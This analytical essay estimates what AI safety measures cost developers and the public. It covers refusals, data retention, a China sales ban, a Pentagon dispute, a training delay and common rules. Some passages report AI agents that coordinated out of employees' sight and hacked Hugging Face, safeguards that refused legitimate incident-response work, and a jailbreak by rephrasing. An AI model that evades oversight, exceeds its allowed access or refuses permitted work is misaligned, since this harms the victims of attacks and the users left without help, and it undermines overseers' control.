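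When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, business customers objected to two of its safety measures. The safeguards blocked too many legitimate requests, and even customers whom Anthropic had promised "zero data retention" now had to let it store their data to use the new models. Anthropic says it deletes this data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

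Both are safety measures in the strict sense, because Anthropic adopted them to prevent or detect harmful use. False refusals lower *v* a little for many customers, while a storage rule can make a product unusable for a few. If 15 percent of buyers can't accept the rule, a company with a 25 percent share of every market segment falls to 21.3 percent overall, even if no other buyer minds. That loss is twice the one from the 0.1 drop in *v*. Many businesses did decline to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

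Anthropic didn't necessarily lose all the revenue from these customers, since they could keep using its older models, which the new rule didn't cover. If a company would have spent $10 million a year on Fable 5 but spends $7 million on an older Claude model instead, Anthropic loses $3 million a year.

In September Anthropic changed both measures. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic said the safeguards on its updated models would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Nicole Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that a new monitoring system would eventually let the company check for misuse without storing customers' data.

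The original measures therefore lasted about three months, though customers still had to wait for the full replacement. The large cuts in interventions so soon after launch suggest that much of the early nuisance came from imprecise safeguards, and that Anthropic could fix this without giving up protection. Anthropic may instead have accepted more risk to win customers back. The percentages don't show how many harmful requests the new safeguards miss, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

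Nobody knows how much revenue the complaints cost. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million. If revenue would have grown by 50 percent without the two measures, they cost Anthropic about $580 million in the third quarter. But Mowshowitz lists other possible reasons for the slower growth: customers disliked three of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some people claim that AI use dips in the third quarter. Nobody has published figures that separate these effects.

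OpenAI's safeguards may have limited how many customers switched to it. Before Astra's broad release, the company warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Customers tired of false refusals have less reason to switch to a rival model that also has them.

### Customers in China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He didn't say what period the figure covered or how the company had calculated it.

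Only part of this decision counts as a safety measure. Anthropic feared that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from its models, and preventing that is meant to reduce harm. It also wanted to stop Chinese developers from using Claude's answers to train competing models, which protects its business whether or not it makes anyone safer. An analyst can't divide the lost revenue between the two aims, because the same ban serves both.

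The net loss may be smaller than the sales Anthropic turned away. If the company was short of chips, it could have sold that computing power to someone else. Suppose it turned away $300 million in Chinese business and sold the freed capacity to customers on its waiting list for $280 million. The ban would have cost it $20 million in revenue. The loss would be close to $300 million only if the chips had stayed idle.

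### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, produced revenue estimates under oath. According to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded permission in autumn 2025 to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude couldn't carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

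The refusal is a safety measure in the strict sense, since Anthropic meant it to prevent harm from uses it considered unsafe. The government did much more than end a contract. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

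Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated the possible losses in a declaration quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers stopped using Claude in their work for the department but kept using it elsewhere, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk. If defence contractors and similar customers decided that any business with Anthropic was too dangerous, revenue from them could fall by 50 to 100 percent. Rao put the possible loss across the whole company at "multiple billions of dollars" after allowing for how likely each customer was to react so strongly.

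An estimate like this multiplies the revenue from each group of customers by the chance that they cut their spending and the share they would cut. For example, if customers with government ties spend $10 billion a year, have a 30 percent chance of taking the broad view and would cut their spending by 75 percent if they did, the expected loss is $2.25 billion. Doubling the 30 percent chance would double the expected loss, and Rao had to judge that chance within days of an unprecedented order.

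Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, had told the public on 5 March that the designation didn't affect the vast majority of customers. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was counting customers and describing the legal scope of the government's letter, while Rao's higher figure was for revenue and included customers who might leave because of fear.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But on 26 March the court suspended the government's measures, so the conditions Rao's higher estimate assumed never fully arose. According to Nolan, Anthropic's revenue rose 58 percent in March despite the uncertainty, and by early April it had reached a rate of $30 billion a year. This doesn't disprove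 the estimate, because revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

The legal outcome is still open. In August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but in September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a separate exclusion under another law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and in late November Samuel Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned of possible "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors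 include human extinction*, 2026).

How much of this loss to attribute to the safety measure depends on why the government acted. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, so losing it would cost at most about $100 million a year. The district court found that the government imposed the wider penalties to make an example of Anthropic for its public criticism. If that is right, a quieter refusal might have cost little more than the department's own business. The government argued that it would have judged the risk to be the same if Anthropic had refused without any public statements. If the government is right, the wider losses are also a cost of the refusal. Even using Rao's figures for both, the two estimates differ by billions of dollars.

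### Safety as a selling point

Some customers prefer a more careful developer. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want to buy, because "businesses value trust and reliability". On the cover of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

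The logit model can include such gains. Suppose a safety measure raises *v* by 0.3 for 30 percent of buyers and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 70 percent. If only one of four otherwise equal companies adopted the measure, it would win 31.0 percent of the first group and 23.2 percent of the second. Its overall share would rise from 25 to 25.5 percent, although most buyers dislike the measure.

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview may have earned Anthropic goodwill and later business. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". About 40 organisations had access, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic also promised to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs, so it paid for some of this goodwill. No public figures show how much business the release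 brought in, and customers may simply have wanted the strongest model.

Safeguards can also protect revenue by preventing a shutdown. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable just by rephrasing a question, and had taken their findings to the White House. If a stronger safeguard would have prevented the restrictions, the sales saved would have reduced the safeguard's net cost.

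### What share prices can show

An event study uses a company's share price to estimate how an announcement changed its value. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so the method can in principle capture losses that don't yet appear in sales. The analyst first estimates how the shares usually move with the market, then calculates:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

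If a share normally rises 1 percent when the market does, and it falls 2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is −3 percent, or a loss of $3 billion for a company worth $100 billion. The analyst then checks whether the movement is large compared with the share's usual daily changes.

This method gives a result that is hard to believe when applied to Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.86 percent that day, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the same exchange, rose 1.45 percent. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, the abnormal return was 14.4 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, this would mean that the delay had created $144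 billion in value.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Barbara Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That was less than two weeks before the announcement, and with Thanksgiving in between, it left only five daily changes in closing price. Analysts normally use 100 or more to estimate how a share moves with the market.

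The few available daily price changes were also large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported that the shares had risen by 10.98 percent on the previous trading day. If the typical daily change was 7 percent, an announcement would have to move the price by about 14 percent for an analyst to confidently distinguish its effect from ordinary variation. If a delay reduced the company's value by 2 percent, the effect would be too small to detect, even though it would amount to $20 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

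Other news overlapped with the announcement. MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its share indexes on 1 December, which gave the many investment funds that copy those indexes a reason to buy. At 13:53 UTC, EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were already up more than 3 percent before the market opened. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) appeared 14 minutes later, though some investors may have seen Amodei's essay earlier.

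Investors also expected Anthropic to announce a discovery that would challenge a new encryption standard, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described similar rumours over the weekend and noted that some experts thought them overblown. Investors could value a company more highly if it seemed to have made such a discovery, even if they expected the training delay to cost it money.

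A different time window wouldn't solve the problem. The shares were up about 7 percent when the market opened and more than twice that by the close, so the result depends heavily on when the analyst stops measuring. A window of several days would include the 3 December news, reported in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), that Anthropic would join another widely copied index. A window of a few minutes would avoid most other news but would fall before the market opened, when few people trade and prices are less reliable.

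Even without the other news, the price would have reflected more than the delay. In the same essay, Amodei announced that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety and security work, and proposed rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. Investors could have disliked the delay but welcomed the rules. They might also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was far enough ahead to slow down. A better test would use a safety measure that a company announces separately from other plans, on a day with little other news, after its shares have traded for at least several months.

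## What does the measure cost if every developer has to adopt it?

If a law makes every developer adopt a safety measure, customers can't avoid it by switching to a rival, so developers keep most of the sales that one acting alone would lose. They still pay for the extra chips and staff, and customers still get some services late or not at all.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each charge $100 for a job and spend $40 on computing power to do it. A customer values A's work at $150 and B's at $145, so chooses A. Then a filter wrongly blocks the request.

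| Change caused by the filter | Only A has the filter | Both have it |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit | −$60 | −$60 |
| B's profit | +$60 | $0 |
| Customer's gain (value less price) | −$5 | −$50 |
| Social cost | $5 | $110 |

A's private cost is $60 in both cases. When only A has the filter, B earns the $60 that A loses, and the social cost is only $5, because B's work is worth that much less to the customer. When both have it, nobody does the job, and the social cost is almost twice A's private cost. A rule that covers every developer can therefore make false refusals more harmful, because users can't take their requests elsewhere.

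If monitoring adds $10 of computing to each job, society loses $10 per monitored job whether one developer monitors or both do. If both have to monitor, they can raise their prices to $110, which moves the cost to customers without reducing it. One company can usually rent 6 percent more chips without affecting the market, but if every large developer needs them at once, rents may rise. Part of the higher rent is a transfer to the chips' owners. The social cost is the work that other users of those chips have to give up.

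### Market shares under a common rule

In the earlier example, four companies each started with 25 percent of the market, and one adopted a measure that customers slightly disliked. The same logit formula gives the market shares when more companies adopt the measure.

| Companies with the measure | Share of each company with it | Share of each company without it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23.2% | 25.6% |
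| Three | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| All four | 25.0% | – |

If the fourth company is abroad and the rule doesn't cover it, each of the other three loses about 0.6 points, a third of what a company loses by acting alone. In a market worth $200 billion a year, each of the three loses about $1.3 billion, and the foreign company gains $3.8 billion.

These shares hold only if no customer leaves the market. Suppose instead that customers can also buy nothing, and that this option is as attractive as each product was before the measure. Each company then starts with 20 percent of customers. If all four adopt the measure, each falls to 19.6 percent and loses about 2 percent of its sales, compared with 8 percent if it adopts the measure alone.

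Customers in the example dislike the measure about as much as a 7 percent price rise. If all four companies adopt it and everyone keeps buying, the companies' market shares and revenue stay the same, but customers lose the equivalent of roughly $14 billion a year. If only one company adopts it, customers lose a little over $3 billion, because most of them use other products. Developers may therefore support a common rule that is expensive for the public.

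US competition law is strict about agreements between rivals for a similar reason. If four companies agreed to sell 10 percent less and prices rose by 15 percent, their combined revenue would rise by 3.5 percent at their customers' expense. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A company can lawfully decide on its own to pause, but a formal agreement between companies to pause carries a serious legal risk. A law requiring the pause would largely remove that risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

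### Safety spending in a race

The market-share example takes the safety measure as given, but developers choose how careful to be, partly by looking at their rivals. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) in which each competitor divides its spending between safety and performance. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance spending makes the competitor stronger relative to the others. In this model, the safety tax is the performance a competitor gives up by spending on safety.

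Cheaper computing power lets every developer buy more safety and more performance, but it doesn't always make the outcome safer. If the developers are identical, it improves safety if safety would grow faster than performance when they all increased both kinds of spending by the same proportion. If performance would grow faster, which is likely if stronger AI systems are much harder to make safe, cheaper compute reduces safety and a tax on compute would improve it.

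Safety also depends on how close the race is. A competitor with an overwhelming lead can be careful without losing the race. Evenly matched competitors spend less on safety, and the outcome can be especially bad when the leader is only slightly ahead, because those behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. A modest subsidy for a careful developer can also backfire by encouraging its rivals to take more risks. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager expect better results from help that depends on how developers behave, such as cheaper compute for those that pass a safety audit. A minimum level of safety spending for all developers would do more, since none could cut below it to improve performance.

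### What customers would give up

Gan's model of how a developer divides its computing power gives a way to measure the services that customers lose. It covers the period, 18 months on the "full speed" path, in which AI goes from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan measures the value of customers' services in any month with an index:

value = √(model quality × compute serving customers)

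The index discounts later services by 3 percent a year. Value grows with the square root of customers' compute, so they need four times as much compute to get twice the value, and they lose relatively little when a developer takes a small part of it away. If their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they lose 22 percent of their compute but only about 11.5 percent of the value.

Gan uses this loss as the main example. It equals about two months of average services during the 18-month period, but less than 0.4 percent of all services over five years, because later services are so much larger and better.

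The compute taken from customers raises safety research's share of the developer's compute from 5 to 14.8 percent. In the simulation, this lowers the probability of losing control of AI during the period from 75 to 58 percent. The probability falls to 51 percent, for the same loss of services, if the developer does most of the extra safety research early. In that case, the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Customers lose less when the compute is taken early because models are still weak, and safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come.

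The developer could instead take the compute from research that makes models more capable. Customers would keep their share of the chips but get better models later. Each percentage point taken from this research delays the end of the period by about three days. The extra time also lets safety knowledge build up, so the reduction in risk is 25 percent larger than when the point is taken from customers.

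Which source is better for customers depends on whether the research chips can serve customers once the period ends. If the chips can, customers lose a lot of services when the period finishes late, but they lose much less if the chips are suited only to training. The table shows the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) per unit of services lost.

| Source of extra safety compute | Reduction in hazard per unit of lost services |
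|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of them can | 0.111 |

Customers alone should give up the compute if their share of compute after the period would be above 63.5 percent. If their share would be lower, capability research should contribute too.

This threshold is very sensitive to assumptions. If the value of services grew with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, capability research would always be the better source. The developer's starting point also matters, because once more than 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, that research should contribute whatever happens to the developer's chips later. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan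 concludes from this that Anthropic should slow capability research to free compute for extra safety. But the 73 percent includes compute used for free users and other internal work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

Customers lose far more under a much stricter policy. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that puts all its computing power into safety for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its stock of chips has quadrupled, so it can do the same research with an eighth of its compute instead of half and put the rest into safety. The risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

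The loss is spread unevenly over the five years. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and make up for it only because later services are so valuable. A hospital that relies on an AI system today would regard its loss as greater than 13 percent. A milder version with 7.5 months of safety work leads to a 4.1 percent loss if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case.

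### A common speed limit

Both of those models have a single regulated developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between three. Each developer gains by finishing first, but a catastrophe would destroy what all three have built, so each gets the full benefit of its own speed while bearing only part of the danger.

In this simulation, the three racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they all moved at the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. By the model's formula, they would have to nearly stop capability research, cutting it from 50 percent of compute to about 0.06 percent.

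The 69-month figure leaves out what customers would lose by waiting, so it isn't an estimate of the best speed for the public. It does show why developers might accept a common rule that none would follow alone. When only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

How far the risk falls also depends on what the rule covers. If every developer had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety but could still choose its own speed, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. Gan similarly criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much as before from going faster.

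All of these figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed how developers divide their compute and how fast that compute grows, then chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would reproduce another number from the same example. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

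Many people think the risk is far below 75 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk is 10 percent, the early safety research that cut the risk from 75 percent to 51 percent lowers it to about 5.3 percent. The risk falls by almost half, but by less than 5 percentage points instead of 24, and customers lose just as much.

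### Amodei's waiting period as a common rule

The legal waiting period Amodei has proposed would bind every frontier developer that trains a significantly more capable model. According to the text Lifland quotes, a government agency could extend it well beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. Developers could still sell the new model while they waited to use it in their research, so customers would wait longer only for later models.

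The same wait delays some developers more than others, because their new models speed up their research by different amounts. Suppose the leader's new model would make its research 50 percent faster, and a follower's would make its own 20 percent faster. By the earlier formula, a 60-day wait sets the leader back 20 days and the follower 10, so the leader's advantage shrinks by 10 days. Companies that use AI less in their research are also delayed less. The follower might not have to wait at all if its new model only matches one that the leader already has, depending on how the law defines "significantly greater capabilities".

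Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Smaller developers would gain some ground while the largest wait. They would also avoid the other requirements, which include risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the company. These requirements have large fixed costs, which take a bigger share of a small company's revenue. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that earns $60 billion but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. The exemption protects small companies, but a company about to reach the frontier would face all the requirements at once and might prefer to stay just below it.

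Foreign developers are harder to deal with. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day wait would use up all of a four-month lead, or half of an eight-month lead, if the rival did not slow down. It probably would slow somewhat. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy. But a foreign developer that gets access to a new American model could use it for research immediately, while the company that made it has to wait.

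According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and wants tighter export controls to protect that lead. The many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary would outlast any American lead, so the rule would have to include China. Such agreements are difficult but have a precedent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

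### The public's cost of delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower AI progress but also describes the benefits AI could bring. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

During a delay, people lose only the benefits that the next models would add to those already in use, but those benefits could be very large. If future AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a delay of 126 days, as in Gould and Bostock's simulation, would lead to about 345,000 deaths that it could have prevented, and no company's accounts would include them.

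The 345,000 deaths equal 0.004 percent of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. On a simple count of lives, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.004 percentage points, which is tiny compared with even the lowest risk estimates above. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether delay reduces the risk at all, and whether it would last only 126 days.

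Delay can increase the risk if safety research achieves too little in the extra time. In Gan's model, slower capability research helps only if safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as assumed. Below that, people spend longer with dangerous models and don't learn enough to make up for it. Delay could also increase the risk if it put a less careful developer in the lead.

The delay could last much longer than planned if investors lose interest. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment, and that a pause would probably end that growth and cause an "AI winter". If a pause had a 10 percent chance of delaying AI by 20 years, the expected delay would be two years. In the example, that means two million deaths, and the pause would have to reduce risk by about 0.024 percentage points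 to offset them. That reduction is still small, but wolajacy mainly fears that people might never build superintelligence, which would make the loss far greater.

That argument applies more to a complete pause than to a waiting period, during which companies can keep training and selling models. Other rules that apply to every developer could protect revenue too. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. By Gan's measure, customers who now get 45 percent of compute would at first receive about 25 percent more value, provided they could use all the extra compute. They would be worse off only once the models they could have had without the rule were more than 1.56 times as good as the ones they had under it.

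### A single joint project

Developers could also combine their frontier research in one project to avoid paying for the same work several times. If four companies each spend $5 billion on training similar models, one joint model could free $15 billion. They would also have to develop each safeguard only once, and would no longer need to race each other. Gan finds a similar effect if developers share all their research findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, each developer takes the whole danger into account, and they slow down to the speed that is best for them jointly.

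The project would still pay for the chips that run its monitors and filters, because it would serve the same customers. A month of extra testing would still delay the new model by up to a month for everyone. Without competition, the project could charge higher prices, and a researcher whose legitimate request it refused would have no other frontier model to try. Any country or company outside the project would still be a rival, so some pressure to hurry would remain.

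## Why is the cost of caution that was never tried hard to observe?

Developers can measure the effects of the filters they run and record when their pauses start and end. For a precaution nobody has tried, such as a year-long waiting period, they have only simulations and guesses. They don't know how much time, compute and revenue they would have lost by adopting it, or how much harm resulted from doing without it. A sensible decision needs estimates of both, and an estimate of one gives no information about the other.

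### Developers try the cheap measures first

Suppose ten possible measures would cost a developer from 1 to 10 units, each a different whole number, and it adopts only those that cost 3 or less. The adopted measures cost 2 units on average, and the untried ones would have cost 7. Anyone who judges by the adopted measures will expect the next one to cost about 2 units, but it would cost at least 4. This is selection bias, which occurs when the cases people can observe differ systematically from the ones they can't.

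Even randomised trials can mislead if the first sites to run them are unusual. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* examined 111 randomised trials of Opower's energy-saving programmes, covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten trials substantially overstated how well the programmes worked at the next 101 sites. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to take part, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect fell as they expanded. Similarly, the first developers to adopt a safety measure may be those with the best software for it, and they may start with the work it disrupts least.

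The bias is weaker when developers choose for reasons other than cost. They may adopt a costly measure because it prevents a lot of harm, or because an accident leaves them little choice. OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face is useful evidence because few companies would have chosen it if they were trying to keep costs low.

Developers also have to choose measures by estimated cost, and the estimates can be wrong. Suppose every measure would cost 5 units, but a developer estimates 3 for half of them and 7 for the rest. It adopts the ones it expects to cost 3, finds that they cost 5, and never learns that the others would have cost 5 too. In this example, the average cost of the adopted measures is a good guide to the cost of the untried ones, and the developer's estimates for the untried ones are too high.

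### Costs that fall with use

First estimates can also be too high because people get better at things they do often. Engineers describe this with an experience curve:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here *x* is the total amount built so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* determines how fast the cost falls. Each time *x* doubles, the cost falls by a fraction of 1 − 2^(−b). The capital cost of equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from coal power plant smoke fell by about 11 percent per doubling. At that rate, a cost that starts at 7 units falls to 4.9 after three doublings and 3.9 after five. Software costs can fall much faster, as the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers did.

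Costs fall only if someone works on reducing them. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that regulation did more than public research spending to stimulate inventions for controlling sulphur dioxide, and that the expectation of regulation also helped. Power plants gained operating experience as the technology spread. If AI is similar, a measure that no developer expects to need will stay expensive because nobody has a reason to improve it. A developer who correctly says the measure is expensive today could therefore still be wrong about what it would cost after two years under a rule.

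But costs aren't guaranteed to fall with experience. *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) says there is still no definitive answer to whether they always fall or can also rise. Monitoring could become more expensive if AI models get better at hiding what they do. Experience also can't shorten a delay fixed by law, such as a 60-day wait.

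Measures that get adopted tend to be the less costly ones, so an analyst who extrapolates from them will underestimate the cost of an untried measure. Costs also tend to fall with experience, which makes an estimate based on a measure's first version too high. An analyst can't assume that these errors cancel out, because they affect different kinds of evidence.

### Plans that outsiders can't see

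Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. To estimate how much it gave up, an analyst would need the plans Anthropic would otherwise have followed. Companies keep such plans confidential, partly because rivals could use them.

Some readers of StanislavKrym's post thought that Anthropic was unlikely to have faked its training delay. One expected that an employee would expose a company that used a pause as cover for racing ahead, and another thought that faking a delay would lose the company trust for very little gain. These are good reasons to believe that the delay was real, but they don't show whether it lasted six weeks or three, because a company can be honest about a delay and still have only a vague idea of when training would otherwise have started.

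Managers can also change a plan before anyone writes it down because of the safety work they expect it to require. If they think that a model with strong hacking skills would need four months of testing, they may build a weaker model instead. There is then no testing or launch delay to measure, but the company still loses the difference in value between the two models.

Work that serves both safety and product quality has no single correct price. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a testing system. It would have spent $7 million on a simpler one if it cared only about product quality, and $8 million if it cared only about safety. The safety measure therefore costs $3 million, the amount the company would save without it. Product quality adds $2 million, and the other $5 million serves both. But the company could report $8 million, or even the full $10 million, as safety spending without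 making up the figure.

### Harm that company accounts leave out

The harm from skipping a safety measure is hard to see because it is rare, often comes late, and may fall on other people. Suppose a missing safeguard gives a company a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without an accident. If courts would make it pay a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that prevents the accident for $30 million a year would therefore save society as a whole $70 million a year, even though the company would be $20 million a year worse off.

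Harm can come long after the decision that allowed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the July attack, leaving notes for each other on a message board that employees didn't know about. If OpenAI saved money that spring by not monitoring those agents more closely, it would have recorded the saving months before any of the harm occurred.

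The largest omission is harm to people outside the company. According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, about 30 percent of the prospectus deals with risks, but only as possible costs to Anthropic's shareholders. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks and proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else. The register's cases, such as people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, show that such harm is real, but they don't estimate it in money, and many involve systems that Anthropic didn't make.

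### What the Hugging Face investigation cost

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a rare case where part of the cost of an AI accident is public. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills without its usual filters to find out the most they could do. In early August, OpenAI staff said they had used 3 million chip-hours to investigate, mostly by having AI models search more than 7 billion logs.

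In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reports that three experts on AI infrastructure valued this much computing at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip. Forlini thought $7 million was a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the chips from its research budget instead of paying for more, but using them still had an opportunity cost. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing power at a 70 percent margin. At that margin, computing that costs OpenAI $7 million sells for about $23 million, so OpenAI could have lost that much revenue if the chips would otherwise have served customers.

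The estimate covers only the computing power used for the investigation. It leaves out the staff who ran it, the outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and the slowdown in research. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". If the later two-week pause in reinforcement learning left the equivalent of 20,000 chips idle (an invented number), it wasted 6.7 million chip-hours, more than twice what the investigation used.

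OpenAI then rebuilt much of its security, which it said took substantial engineering work and came at "great cost". It is unclear how much of this to count, because the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. The same applies to the extra computing power for monitoring.

Legal costs came later. A safety group sued OpenAI on 30 September, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the group wants an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI says the case has no merit. The attack could also lower the price of OpenAI's shares when the company goes public.

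Some of the harm fell on other organisations. Hugging Face's staff had to stop the attack and reconstruct what had happened. According to Fortune (2026), they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but safeguards made the models refuse much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic's safeguards therefore delayed the victim of an accident at OpenAI. OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four other online services and exploited an unknown flaw in a software product called Artifactory. Its maker then had to fix the flaw, which was also useful, since criminals might have found it first.

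Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, the money would support cyber defence across Hugging Face's community, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to pay. The request is for future protection, not an estimate of the damage. The $4 million to $15 million range is best read as a minimum for the whole accident.

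### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

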